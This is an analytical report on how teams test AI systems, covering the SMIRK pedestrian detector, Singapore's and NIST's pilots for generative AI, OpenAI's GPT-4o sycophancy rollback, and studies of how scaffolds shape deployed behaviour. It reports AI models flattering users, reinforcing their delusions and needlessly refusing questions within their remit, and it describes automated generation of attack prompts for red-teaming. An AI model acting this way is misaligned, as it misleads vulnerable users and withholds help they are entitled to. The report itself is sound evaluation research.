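SMIRK's robustness requirements call for the component to recognise pedestrians whatever their pose, size or appearance, and to perform as required in every situation within its operating conditions. None has its own numerical target. To test them, the team listed the operating conditions in an operational design domain, a description of where and when a system is meant to work. They then generated images of eight simulated figures, each in 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, and divided the results into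 slices, such as running pedestrians, children, and people partly outside the picture.

The component missed 22% of people at the edge of the picture, which Borg and colleagues recorded as a known weakness. They also looked closely at children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and found that the component missed only 0.81% of those within 50 metres.

The results for men are worse. All the men in the verification images are copies of one figure, a road worker. The component missed him in 54 images without the anomaly detector and in 2,600 with it. The published counts imply that all the additional misses were within 50 metres, and that the component missed him in nearly 9% of the images that showed him at that range. This exceeds the 7% limit, although the average for all pedestrians is 3.2%. The training images included no road workers, so the anomaly detector probably rejected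 him because of his clothes.

The requirement doesn't specify whether the 7% applies to every slice or only to the average, so it's unclear whether this counts as a failure. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose a rule that would settle it. They divide the operating conditions into partial domains, such as sun and rain, and attach the performance requirements to each. A model is robust if it meets its requirements in all the partial domains, which together must cover all the conditions that matter to it. The team can leave out irrelevant conditions, such as air temperature in the paper's example, but must record that it did.

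This seems the most useful definition of robustness for a developer, because it turns robustness into ordinary tests with pass marks. It also avoids the weakness in ISO/IEC 25059's definition, under which a consistently bad system counts as robust. The pharmacy could apply its limit on dangerous answers separately to each language, to misspelt drug names and to questions about children. This would require more test questions, since each group needs enough to give a clear result.

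SMIRK's verification set has 208,884 images, but they show only three different people, so they provide very little evidence about robustness to differences in people's appearance. Patel and Jung counted recordings instead of frames for the same reason.

### What a human can still see

Listing the conditions doesn't establish how much frost or blur a model has to tolerate. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) sets the limit at the point where people start to make mistakes.

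They used a checklist of hazards for computer vision to choose eight ways of altering a picture, including frost, blur and lower contrast. To compare them on one scale, they defined the visual change

$$\Delta_v = 1 - \text{VIF}$$

where VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing measure of how good an altered picture looks compared with the original. Alterations that people can't see, or that improve the picture, count as 0. At a value close to 1, little of the original is left.

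About 2,000 people took part online. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second and decided whether it contained a car. Each type of alteration had 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures, and five people judged each picture. The researchers sorted the pairs by visual change and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. For frost, accuracy did not fall significantly up to a visual change of 0.84, and people's answers stayed consistent, whether right or wrong, up to 0.91.

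Each figure sets the limit for one requirement on the model. For visual changes up to 0.84, the model must be at least as accurate on the frosted pictures as on the originals. For changes up to 0.91, it must keep its original answers as often as it does when the pictures have hardly changed. The second requirement takes less work to test because nobody has to label the pictures.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, although some lost little accuracy. Frost lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points in the six models that worked with ordinary photographs, and by 1.9 to 5.3 points in the seven that worked with very small, blurry pictures. Even a model that lost nothing would normally fail, because the test adds a margin for sampling error. For one model tested with random noise, the measured loss was 0.45 points and the margin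 was about 1 point, so the model would have had to do better on noisy pictures than on clean ones. A more sensible test would set an acceptable loss in advance, ideally based on the hazard, and check whether the model stays within it.

The tolerances depend on the experiment. For the small pictures, the tolerance for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84, and Hu and colleagues say that the values can't be transferred from one kind of image to another, so a team working on pedestrians would have to repeat the experiment with images of pedestrians. The tolerances also depend on the number of participants, since a larger experiment can detect a smaller drop in accuracy. Drivers usually have more than a fifth of a second to look, so they can probably cope with more frost than these requirements cover.

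Still, the method replaces an arbitrary range of test images with one that a team can justify, and AMLAS allows teams to decide what risk is tolerable by comparison with an existing system. The pharmacy could do something similar with misspelt drug names. If pharmacists agree on which medicine a customer means, the assistant should recognise it too, and otherwise it should ask the customer.

### Closing the gap between hazard and score

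SMIRK's borrowed percentages are typical of the field. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) surveyed the literature and found little work that derives such requirements systematically or links them to the safety of the whole system. They found no agreed definition of robustness and few concrete ways to trace a model's requirements back to their source. They also criticize AMLAS, which Hawkins helped to write, for setting out what teams need to demonstrate without giving detailed methods for doing it. Pai's calculation for the aircraft brake is one example of such a method.

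The car industry has had its own document on AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800, since 2024. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 derive safety requirements for an AI system from those of the vehicle, but they still have to work out what score a particular network needs.

Shahbeigi and colleagues attempt this in their case study of a system that keeps a car in the centre of a motorway lane. They start with a probability of less than $10^{-8}$ per hour that the car leaves its safe area. They use the size of the car and the lane, among other things, to work out that the car's estimated position may be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for at most 143 images in a row. They then derive that the network that detects lane markings needs an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall above 0.910 and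 a precision above 0.995.

This chain is much clearer than SMIRK's, but its last step relies on judgement. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that the risk grows by a factor of 1.05 per image, to allow for errors that persist from one image to the next. They calculate a maximum error rate of 0.027, or a minimum accuracy of 0.973. They then lower the required accuracy to 0.889, citing other safeguards in the design and the results of validation. This permits about four times the calculated error rate, and they give no calculation for the increase. The 0.027 is also hard to check, because they leave the full derivation to a later paper. Simply multiplying the error rate by 1.05 for each of the 143 images would give a far stricter limit.

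Their requirement for the position of the markings mistakenly limits the mean squared error to 0.66 metres. Squared error is measured in square metres, and a value of 0.66 corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is more than the car can tolerate.

Shahbeigi and colleagues are stricter about blind spots. They argue that developers can't use a probability to justify a failure that a certain input always triggers, so they have to eliminate such failures before release. If testers find any failure during validation that they can reproduce, the earlier assumptions no longer hold and the team must repeat the safety process. Under this rule, SMIRK's developers would have had to find out why their component so often rejected the road worker.

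## Generative AI applications: how Singapore's and NIST's pilots chose their tests

SMIRK's engineers knew what a right answer was, since an image either shows a pedestrian or it doesn't. An application built on a language model may have to answer thousands of questions in free text, and its owners often can't agree on what a good answer is. Government bodies in Singapore and the United States have run pilots to find out how to test such applications.

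The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The participants were 17 organisations that had deployed a generative AI application and 16 specialist testing firms. They came from Singapore and eight other jurisdictions, and the applications covered ten industries, including healthcare and banking. Sixteen applications were live, seven of them only for limited groups of users. Twelve applications had a person in the workflow. The testers had to be external and test the whole application, not just the model in it. The foundation did not ask for the test results, so its report covers how the teams chose their tests but not how the applications scored.

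### From a long list of risks to a short one

Each deployer began by naming the risks that mattered most to it. Some pairs, such as the consultancy PwC and the bank Standard Chartered, started with a comprehensive framework of generative AI risks and rated how important each risk was for the deployer's application. Others started with the concerns of the deployer and the people affected, and used frameworks later. One of these pairs tested a customer service chatbot in Malaysia, where a main concern was content that offends religious, cultural or racial sensitivities.

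According to the AI Verify Foundation, the first approach is more reassuring when a company has to satisfy regulators. The second is often faster, but the team may have to justify its choices afterwards. Without scores, the pilot doesn't show which approach found more failures.

Inaccurate, incomplete or fragile output was the most common risk, with 15 applications. Unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use had nine each, damage to reputation and unfair bias had five each, and security and improper disclosure of data had three each.

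### Four applications

Changi General Hospital uses a language model to summarise medical reports and recommend follow-up checks under an established guideline. The risk was a wrong fact or a wrong recommendation for an individual patient. The first test used an automated score to measure how well the final output matched a medical expert's version of the facts and the recommendation. The test cases came from historical patient records, which needed new annotations.

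SoftServe, the testing firm, then added two tests inside the application. One compared the key facts the model had extracted with the correct ones. The other ran the extracted facts through the decision tree behind the guideline to see which recommendation they implied. Ordinary scripts could do both checks without a language model as judge.

These extra tests separate errors that the final score combines. Suppose 10 of 200 recommendations are wrong. If the model extracted a wrong fact in eight of the ten cases, the hospital needs a model that reads reports better and should compare candidates on fact extraction. If the facts were right in eight of the ten, the model misapplied the guideline in those cases. The hospital could then let the decision tree make the recommendation, and the model's knowledge of the guideline would no longer matter.

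The AI Verify Foundation also warns that a standard score for summaries may give every fact the same weight. A summary that includes 19 of the 20 facts in a colonoscopy report would score 95%, even if it leaves out the number of polyps.

AskMax, Changi Airport's chatbot for travellers and visitors, had two testers, and both judged its final replies. One of them, PRISM Eval, looked for unsafe content. The airport and PRISM Eval turned concerns about user safety, public trust and reputation into six categories of behaviour, such as hate and discrimination, according to IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a guide that grew out of the pilot. A program wrote attack prompts for each category, a language model scored AskMax's replies, and the program used the scores to improve its next prompts.

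The other tester, Guardrails AI, also checked whether the chatbot refused questions it should have answered. With the airport's help, it invented types of visitor and generated large numbers of realistic questions they might ask, then checked the replies for invented facts, toxic content and needless refusals. It measured needless refusals as the share of refused requests that were within the chatbot's remit and covered by its documents. A test of the model alone can't produce this figure, because the scope depends on the application. For example, a question about parking is in scope for an airport's chatbot but not for a pharmacy's.

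Resaro tested the robustness of an assistant for anti-money-laundering work, made by the software company Tookitaki. It altered 100 typical queries, for example by inserting numerical and logical errors. It then checked whether the assistant's text contained the right amounts, dates, names and critical instructions.

Standard Chartered's application drafts emails to wealthy clients. The bank measured robustness by generating drafts from the same input and calculating their cosine similarity. Each draft is represented as a list of numbers, and cosine similarity measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. This measures only consistency, so the bank also needed separate measures of invented and contradictory statements. Because the input stays the same, the test also doesn't cover how the application responds to a typing error in a client's record.

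### Ready-made tests, sample sizes and automated judges

The pairs rarely used public benchmarks, except for general risks such as toxic content or insecure code. A public benchmark can't check answers drawn from a company's internal documents. Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or generating suitable test data, the most common difficulty.

Most testers used a few hundred test cases. In *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025) give the usual formula for how many a team needs:

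$$n = \frac{z^2\,\hat{m}(1-\hat{m})}{\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\hat{m}$ is the expected score, $\epsilon$ is the acceptable margin of error, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. An application that is right about 80% of the time needs roughly 246 cases for a margin of 5 percentage points. That many cases can show whether an internal help desk works well enough, but they provide very little information about rare errors. Even if none of 300 answers about doses is dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be 1 in 100, a thousand times the pharmacy's limit.

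The pilot's advice on rare errors contains a mistake. In a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI says it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence, and IMDA repeats the figure. Patel and Jung's formula gives about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is 63%.

Large tests need automated judges, and 13 or 14 of the pairs (the foundation's table and text differ) used a language model to grade answers. Most also had people review results, often to check the automated judge. The foundation warns that the grades depend heavily on the wording of the judge's instructions, that the judge's reasoning is hard to audit, and that the judge can fail without anyone noticing. IMDA adds that such judges can be inconsistent between runs and may prefer longer answers.

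Rare errors make these weaknesses worse. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gives 10 dangerous answers in 100,000, and a judge catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the safe answers. The judge will flag about 1,009 answers, of which nine are dangerous. The flags are useful for deciding which answers a pharmacist should read, but counting them doesn't give an estimate of the error rate.

### The Starter Kit

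IMDA consulted the public on a draft of the Starter Kit until 25 June 2025, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*. It released version 1.0 in January 2026, and that version was still current in August. The draft covered four risks, and version 1.0 added bias in decision making. The guidelines are voluntary.

A developer first decides which risks apply and sets a threshold for each, then runs the tests, and finally judges whether the application has passed. IMDA separates output testing, which treats the application as a black box, from component testing, which looks inside it:

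| Risk | What output tests examine | Components to test | Benchmarks on IMDA's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | accuracy within the application's subject; handling of questions outside it | document retrieval | general facts and law of Singapore, facts about Southeast Asia (all in development) |
| Bias in decision making | differences in outcome between groups; effect of changing one attribute | model, standing instructions, input filters | none, because fairness depends on the use |
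| Undesirable content | which kinds appear and how easily; excessive caution | filters, standing instructions | one available for Western contexts; others in development |
| Data leakage | which data leak and how easily; excessive caution | filters, standing instructions | none, because sensitive data differ between applications |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | resistance to attacks by the user or hidden in other material | filters, standing instructions | several, as reference points |

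A team can either test a component alone or remove it and see how the application's results change. IMDA recommends component tests even when the output looks fine, because a correct answer can hide a fault. If the pharmacy's scaffold fetches the wrong leaflet but the model happens to give the right dose from its training data, the customer gets a correct answer only until the official dose changes.

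IMDA's advice on thresholds goes further than the ISO standards. Like AIST, IMDA wants the team to set thresholds before testing, and the team may adjust them afterwards only with a proper justification. For some failures, such as illegal content, the threshold on a benchmark is zero. For others, the team can compare the application with human performance, similar products, the underlying model or its own previous version. The pharmacy could measure how often its pharmacists give a wrong dose over the telephone, which would be a better basis for its limit than the round number it has now.

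Comparison with the underlying model is a much weaker safety criterion. It checks that building the application hasn't made the model worse, but the model may never have been safe enough for this use. A percentage threshold can also be too lenient for serious errors. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default threshold of 95% safe responses, so an application could give 80 unsafe responses and still pass. Its developers therefore investigate every failure that involves harmful specialised advice, whatever the overall score.

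Model evaluations have a small role in this scheme. The provider's results help the developer estimate how likely a risk is, and the model's scores can serve as a minimum for the application. IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, and more for higher risks. It gives no method for calculating the model's required score from the application's threshold.

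### ARIA: three kinds of test on the same applications

Unlike Singapore, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose the tasks and tests itself and applied them to every participant in its pilot of ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications for three scenarios.

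The scenarios were harmless stand-ins for more serious risks. In TV Spoilers, applications had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, which represented protecting private or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, they had to respect dietary restrictions, a proxy for risks of personalisation. In Pathfinder, they gave travel advice, and the risk was that they would confidently state falsehoods.

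NIST tested each application at three levels. According to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing confirms claimed capabilities, red teaming stress-tests the application, and field testing examines how people normally use it. The name "model testing" is confusing because NIST sent a fixed list of prompts to the application, not to the model inside it, so all three levels are system tests. The lists had only three prompts for TV Spoilers, five for Pathfinder and eight for Meal Planner.

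Seven annotators assessed 508 dialogues, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. An application could break its rules by withholding permitted information as well as by revealing prohibited information. In 111 of 741 answers (15%), the annotators couldn't determine whether an application had broken its rules on questions about television.

NIST combined the answers in what *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) calls a measurement tree. The data are the leaves, and each branch summarises the branches below it by a stated rule. It looks like the ISO tree, but it includes the arithmetic for calculating the top score from the data. In the three examples that NIST (2025) published, the top score equals the worst score among the three levels. This is a sensible choice for safety because a good result at one level can't hide a bad one at another.

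The table gives those scores on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk. Red teaming and field testing include questions that model testing lacks, so the last two columns average only the five annotation questions that all three levels share.

| Scenario | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Red teaming, shared questions | Field testing, shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
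| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

NIST warns against comparing different applications, because each had a different task. Within each application, scores did not agree well across the levels of testing. The fixed prompts gave the lowest score for two applications and by far the highest for the third. On the shared questions, red teaming always found 0.6 to 0.9 points more risk than field testing, as one would expect when testers are trying to provoke failures. The high field score for TV Spoilers came mainly from the testers' own opinions in the questionnaires.

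The Meal Planner result probably reflects the prompts more than the application. The prompts are requests for hot dogs and hamburgers, in turn for a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone with coeliac disease, and one includes the phrase "the more raw, the better". Ordinary users are unlikely to make requests like these one after another. With so few prompts, one or two odd ones can determine the score.

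Three examples without margins of error can't show how well fixed prompts predict real use in general. Greenberg and colleagues consider measurement trees better suited, for now, to describing AI models than to comparing them directly. NIST matched the questions to the quality it was measuring, validity and reliability, only after the tests. In future, it plans to do this at the design stage, which would be closer to starting from a requirement.

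NIST has since moved towards tests that organisations design for themselves. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a draft published in August sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment from an organisation's own objectives. In September, NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations.

### Results that nobody could act on

A test is of little use if nobody knows what to do with the result. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, in fields from healthcare to law enforcement. The interviews took place between February and May 2025 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Two researchers independently coded three interviews, agreed on a shared set of codes with the rest of the team, and then divided up the remaining interviews.

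Twelve of the participants started with "vibe checks", trying the product and going by their impressions. Seventeen collected feedback from users, and 15 worked with experts. Some used public leaderboards to choose a model, but none ran a comprehensive benchmark suite on a finished product. One participant called such suites "bordering on useless". Only three used a language model as a judge. Most of the Singapore pairs used one, but they had specialist testers to set it up.

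Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements. Some results were too vague to act on. A tester told one team that its chatbot was patronising. The team believed her but didn't know whether to change the instructions, the length of the replies or the flow of the conversation. Other results were precise scores that didn't show which component was at fault. One participant described problems that came from a combination of six things, which took a separate set of tests to untangle.

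Some teams hadn't decided what a bad result would mean. One participant asked whether the team would withdraw the product if it scored poorly, and nobody answered. IMDA's rule of setting thresholds in advance might have solved that problem, which more measurement would not have, if the team had also agreed what to do when the product failed.

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal judgement is a necessary adaptation to language models and that researchers should support it instead of trying to replace it. Their argument is convincing for qualities like tone or humour, on which users legitimately disagree, but less so for a medicine dose, where the leaflet gives the right answer.

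They recommend planning evaluation from the start, recording what the team learns, and changing one thing at a time. The last piece of advice is useful but doesn't quite fit their diagnosis, because if faults arise from combinations of components, a change that helps on its own may do harm together with another. Tests inside the application, like those at the hospital, narrow down the cause more directly, but they require detailed records of intermediate steps, which four of the Singapore pairs lacked.

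The study relies on what people said they did, and recruiting through professional networks may have favoured those already interested in evaluation, so the figure of 17 out of 19 is not an estimate for the industry. Still, a five-person startup and a large company described much the same difficulties.

### What an ISO checklist would have added

A team that went through the forty sub-characteristics of ISO/IEC 25010 would have found several, such as recoverability, accountability and fail safe, that hardly appear among the Singapore pilot's priorities. Availability was a concern for Checkmate, though, a service that checks suspected scams, because an attacker might shut it down with a crafted prompt. Some of the gaps are deliberate, since the pilot concentrated on problems specific to generative AI and IMDA expects developers to run ordinary software tests as well. But replaceability deserves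 more attention when a product relies on another company's model, because the team has to repeat most of its tests whenever the provider retires that model.

The checklist would also have left out some of the pilot's main concerns. ISO/IEC 25010 has no heading for unfair bias, offensive content or compliance with rules on investment advice. To cover these, a team would also need ISO/IEC 25059 for fairness and ISO/IEC 25019 for compliance, whereas the deployers listed their concerns without using any of the three standards. AskMax's needless refusals might count under functional completeness, but only the airport can decide which questions its chatbot should answer.

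Ten people in the interview study struggled to agree with colleagues on what they were evaluating. One team settled on "groundedness", whether the customer's documents support an answer, because people objected to it least. The ISO definitions might have helped people agree sooner, although the raters who sorted software defects often disagreed with each other even when they had the definitions.

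One participant's team made test results easier to act on by linking every test to the requirements it checked, so that a failed test showed which requirement the product had not met. The ISO tree doesn't supply such links. The team derived its requirements using system-theoretic process analysis, which starts from the outcomes people want to avoid and identifies the hazards that could lead to them.

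## Two cases in which model tests did not predict the product

A team that links every test to a requirement can also see which requirements have no test. In April 2025, OpenAI discouraged sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. But none of its pre-release checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI then updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans.

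OpenAI was missing a test. An Oxford study examines a different problem, which is that a model's score when tested alone may not hold once the model is part of a product.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, attributes the problem mainly to too much focus on short-term feedback. Most of the detail comes from *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published three days later.

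OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

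Before the release, OpenAI checked the update in four ways:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | generally good |
| Safety evaluations | mostly harm by malicious users, but also answers about suicide and health | no problem reported |
| Hands-on tests by experts | how the model comes across in use | some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
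| A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version | ratings, preferences and patterns of use | users seemed to like it |

OpenAI chose to rely on good numbers over the impressions of a few testers. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

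The A/B test is the most interesting of the four because it tested the whole product with real users and still missed the problem. It relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal the update had added to training. A model trained to win approval will probably do well on a test that measures approval. Testing the system instead of the model doesn't help if the measure can't detect the problem. The fault was mostly in the model, so a model evaluation for sycophancy might well have caught it. The rest of the product played a smaller part, though OpenAI found that memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases.

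The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over its expert testers, and OpenAI largely agrees. It's harder to say what rule OpenAI should have followed, because the company doesn't report how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

OpenAI now lets problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality block a release, even if the only evidence is an indirect measure or testers' judgement. Previously, it had used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch. It also added sycophancy tests to the release process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers in some cases. It promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

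### Which ISO heading would have prompted the test?

Several ISO/IEC 25010 characteristics could apply to flattery, but none fits very well. Functional correctness covers part of the problem, since an assistant that agrees with a false belief gives an inaccurate result, but praise for a reckless plan isn't clearly inaccurate. Risk identification, under safety, would lead a team to test whether the model recognises a person in danger, but OpenAI was already testing answers about suicide and health. User engagement might even have misled the team, because it concerns presenting things in an inviting way that encourages people to continue, which flattery does very well.

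The quality-in-use model in ISO/IEC 25019 is more helpful because it separates satisfaction, which is part of usability, from freedom from risk. The A/B test measured something close to satisfaction. A team that also considered freedom from health risk would have had to ask how answers people like could harm them, and flattery is one of the more obvious ways. Freedom from health risk therefore seems the heading most likely to have prompted the missing test.

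However, OpenAI already had a name for the problem, sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for a while. Its researchers were also studying related issues such as emotional reliance. But OpenAI had no rule that every stated principle needs a test that can stop a release, and the ISO/IEC 25010 quality model doesn't contain one either.

The pharmacy's developer can derive a sycophancy test from her limit on dangerous answers. She asks the assistant about a dose, then asks again as a customer who is sure of the wrong dose, and counts how often the assistant agrees with the wrong dose.

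### Long conversations

She should also try this late in a conversation, because a benchmark of single questions covers only the start. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

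OpenAI's tests have since caught up with some of this. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from the same month, has a set of conversations with many turns and a sycophancy score, on which lower is better. The then-current GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast version 0.052, a fall of 64%. In early trials with real traffic, sycophancy became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The two measures aren't identical, but they agree fairly well, so an evaluation with realistic messages can predict a change in the product. (OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which makes the result from real traffic the more convincing one.)

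The same model had other untested weaknesses. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance and for signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, neither of which OpenAI had run before releasing the version of 15 August. When OpenAI later tested that version, only 51% of its replies were acceptable on the first test and 27% on the second, compared with 98% and 93% for an update released in October. The August scores are low partly because OpenAI built the tests starting from cases that its existing models handled badly, and they do not estimate how often ChatGPT failed in ordinary use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI put the updated model's reliability in longer, more difficult conversations at over 95%.

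Risk can also build up over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short safety notes about earlier conversations, which a separate model writes and ChatGPT uses in rare, serious cases. Safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without absolute rates, because a 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

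The notes are part of the scaffold, so a test of the model alone would miss their effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) addresses this by running difficult conversations with and without this kind of safeguard. Typically, no single message in these conversations reveals the danger. Two benchmarks from outside OpenAI, both from September 2026, measure sycophancy over many turns. *SPINE* (2026) keeps up the pressure on the model, and *FIGS* (2026) tries not to penalise empathy.

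### The same model in ChatGPT and through the API

Researchers usually test a model through its API, the interface that lets programs call it, because that takes less work than typing into ChatGPT. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested whether the API and ChatGPT give the same results in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the API and half in ChatGPT. Another language model played a user with conspiracy theories, signs of mania or pseudoscientific ideas. Two research assistants graded each reply for behaviour such as flattery, reinforcing delusions and pushing back.

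GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, where it also referred users to outside help 40 times as often. The difference was smaller for GPT-5, which behaved better through the API. A researcher with only the API results would have ranked the two models correctly but overestimated how much GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o.

Averages over whole conversations also did not show when the models referred users to help. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 did so about equally often, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent and peaked near the end, when a user who is getting worse needs them more.

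The experiment had only 14 conversations per combination, and the two graders agreed only moderately (their overall scores had a correlation of about 0.5). The difference for GPT-4o is still large enough to take seriously.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with another project's August results from the same API address. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. Their conclusion that safety benchmarking is practically useless when a company can change a model the next day goes too far, because the address they tested has "latest" in its name, so changes are to be expected, and they used a dated version of GPT-5 as their automated grader. The pharmacy should rent a dated version where it can.

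### Deployed behaviour as a function of three things

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, give a general reason for differences like these. They write deployed behaviour as

$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

where $M$ is the model's weights, $S$ is the scaffold and $C$ is the context. Their scaffold includes the prompt, memory, document retrieval, tools and user interface. The context covers who the users are, what the task is, and who oversees the system.

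Their example is a medical assistant. One hospital passes each question straight to the model and returns the first reply. Another uses the same model, but its scaffold makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. Asked about a drug interaction, the first system answers and the second asks for more information. If the scaffolds are $S_1$ and $S_2$, then

$$f(M, S_1, C) \neq f(M, S_2, C)$$

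Any score that depends only on $M$ is the same for both hospitals, so it can't correctly describe both systems. Statisticians would call the system's behaviour non-identifiable, because the data from the model fit at least two different behaviours.

The logic is sound. Crnkovic and colleagues had already made architecture, usage and surroundings separate inputs to a system's properties two decades earlier. The newer work applies the point to alignment, roughly how well an AI system does what people want from it, and tries to show how much it matters in practice.

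### What 16 benchmarks measure

Vishwarupe and colleagues first examined what existing benchmarks cover. They chose ten influential benchmarks and one that tests automated judges, and later added five more. Two outside coders read the papers and documentation and scored each benchmark from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured) on eight properties of an interaction. These included asking for clarification, remembering what the user said, and verification support (helping users check an answer). The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores (kappa = 0.87).

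None of the 16 benchmarks measured verification support. Only $\tau$-bench got even a partial score for letting users steer how the model reaches its answer. Four benchmarks measured interaction, but mostly different aspects of it. WildBench draws on over a million real conversations, yet scores only single responses.

The coders disagreed about verification support in one benchmark, HELM. One coder gave it a 1 for its measures of explanation, but the final score was 0 because borderline cases went to the stricter reading. The total of zero therefore depends slightly on the scoring rules. The researchers also picked the benchmarks for their relevance, so other benchmarks may measure this property.

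At the pharmacy, verification support might mean naming the leaflet and the section that contains the dose. The audit suggests that the developer will probably have to write a test for this herself. But it doesn't show that testing the model alone would be useless. Somebody could add a score for verification support to an existing benchmark, as Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest. This gap resembles the one at OpenAI, which had no test for the property.

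### One scaffold, three models

The second part of the study tests the formula more directly. The researchers gave 15 medical, legal and technical questions to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout under four scaffolds, producing 180 transcripts. One scaffold was a plain chatbot, one told the model to ask for missing information first, one told it to propose a plan and wait for approval, and one told it to state its confidence and assumptions and explain how to check the answer. Twelve of the questions left out important information, and the other three were complete. Two coders scored each transcript from 0 to 2 without knowing which scaffold had produced it, and the lower score counted when they disagreed.

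These are the average scores for verification support on the 12 incomplete questions:

| Model | Plain chatbot | Ask first | Plan and confirm | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The verification scaffold raised Claude's score to the maximum on every question but made no difference to GPT-4o's average. Llama did best with no special instructions, although its differences could be due to chance. A developer choosing a model for verification support would have picked Llama if she compared the models as plain chatbots, but Claude if she compared them with the verification scaffold. This reversal is stronger evidence for the formula than the hospital example because it shows that a team can't measure a scaffold's effect on one model and add it to another model's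 score.

The result for GPT-4o is odd. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the model "saturated", but its score of 0.33 is close to the bottom of the scale. The scaffold included explicit instructions to give confidence, assumptions and ways to check, and an invented example in the paper shows GPT-4o supplying all three and scoring 2. This result needs replication before anyone relies on it. Twelve questions per cell could also be too few to detect a moderate effect.

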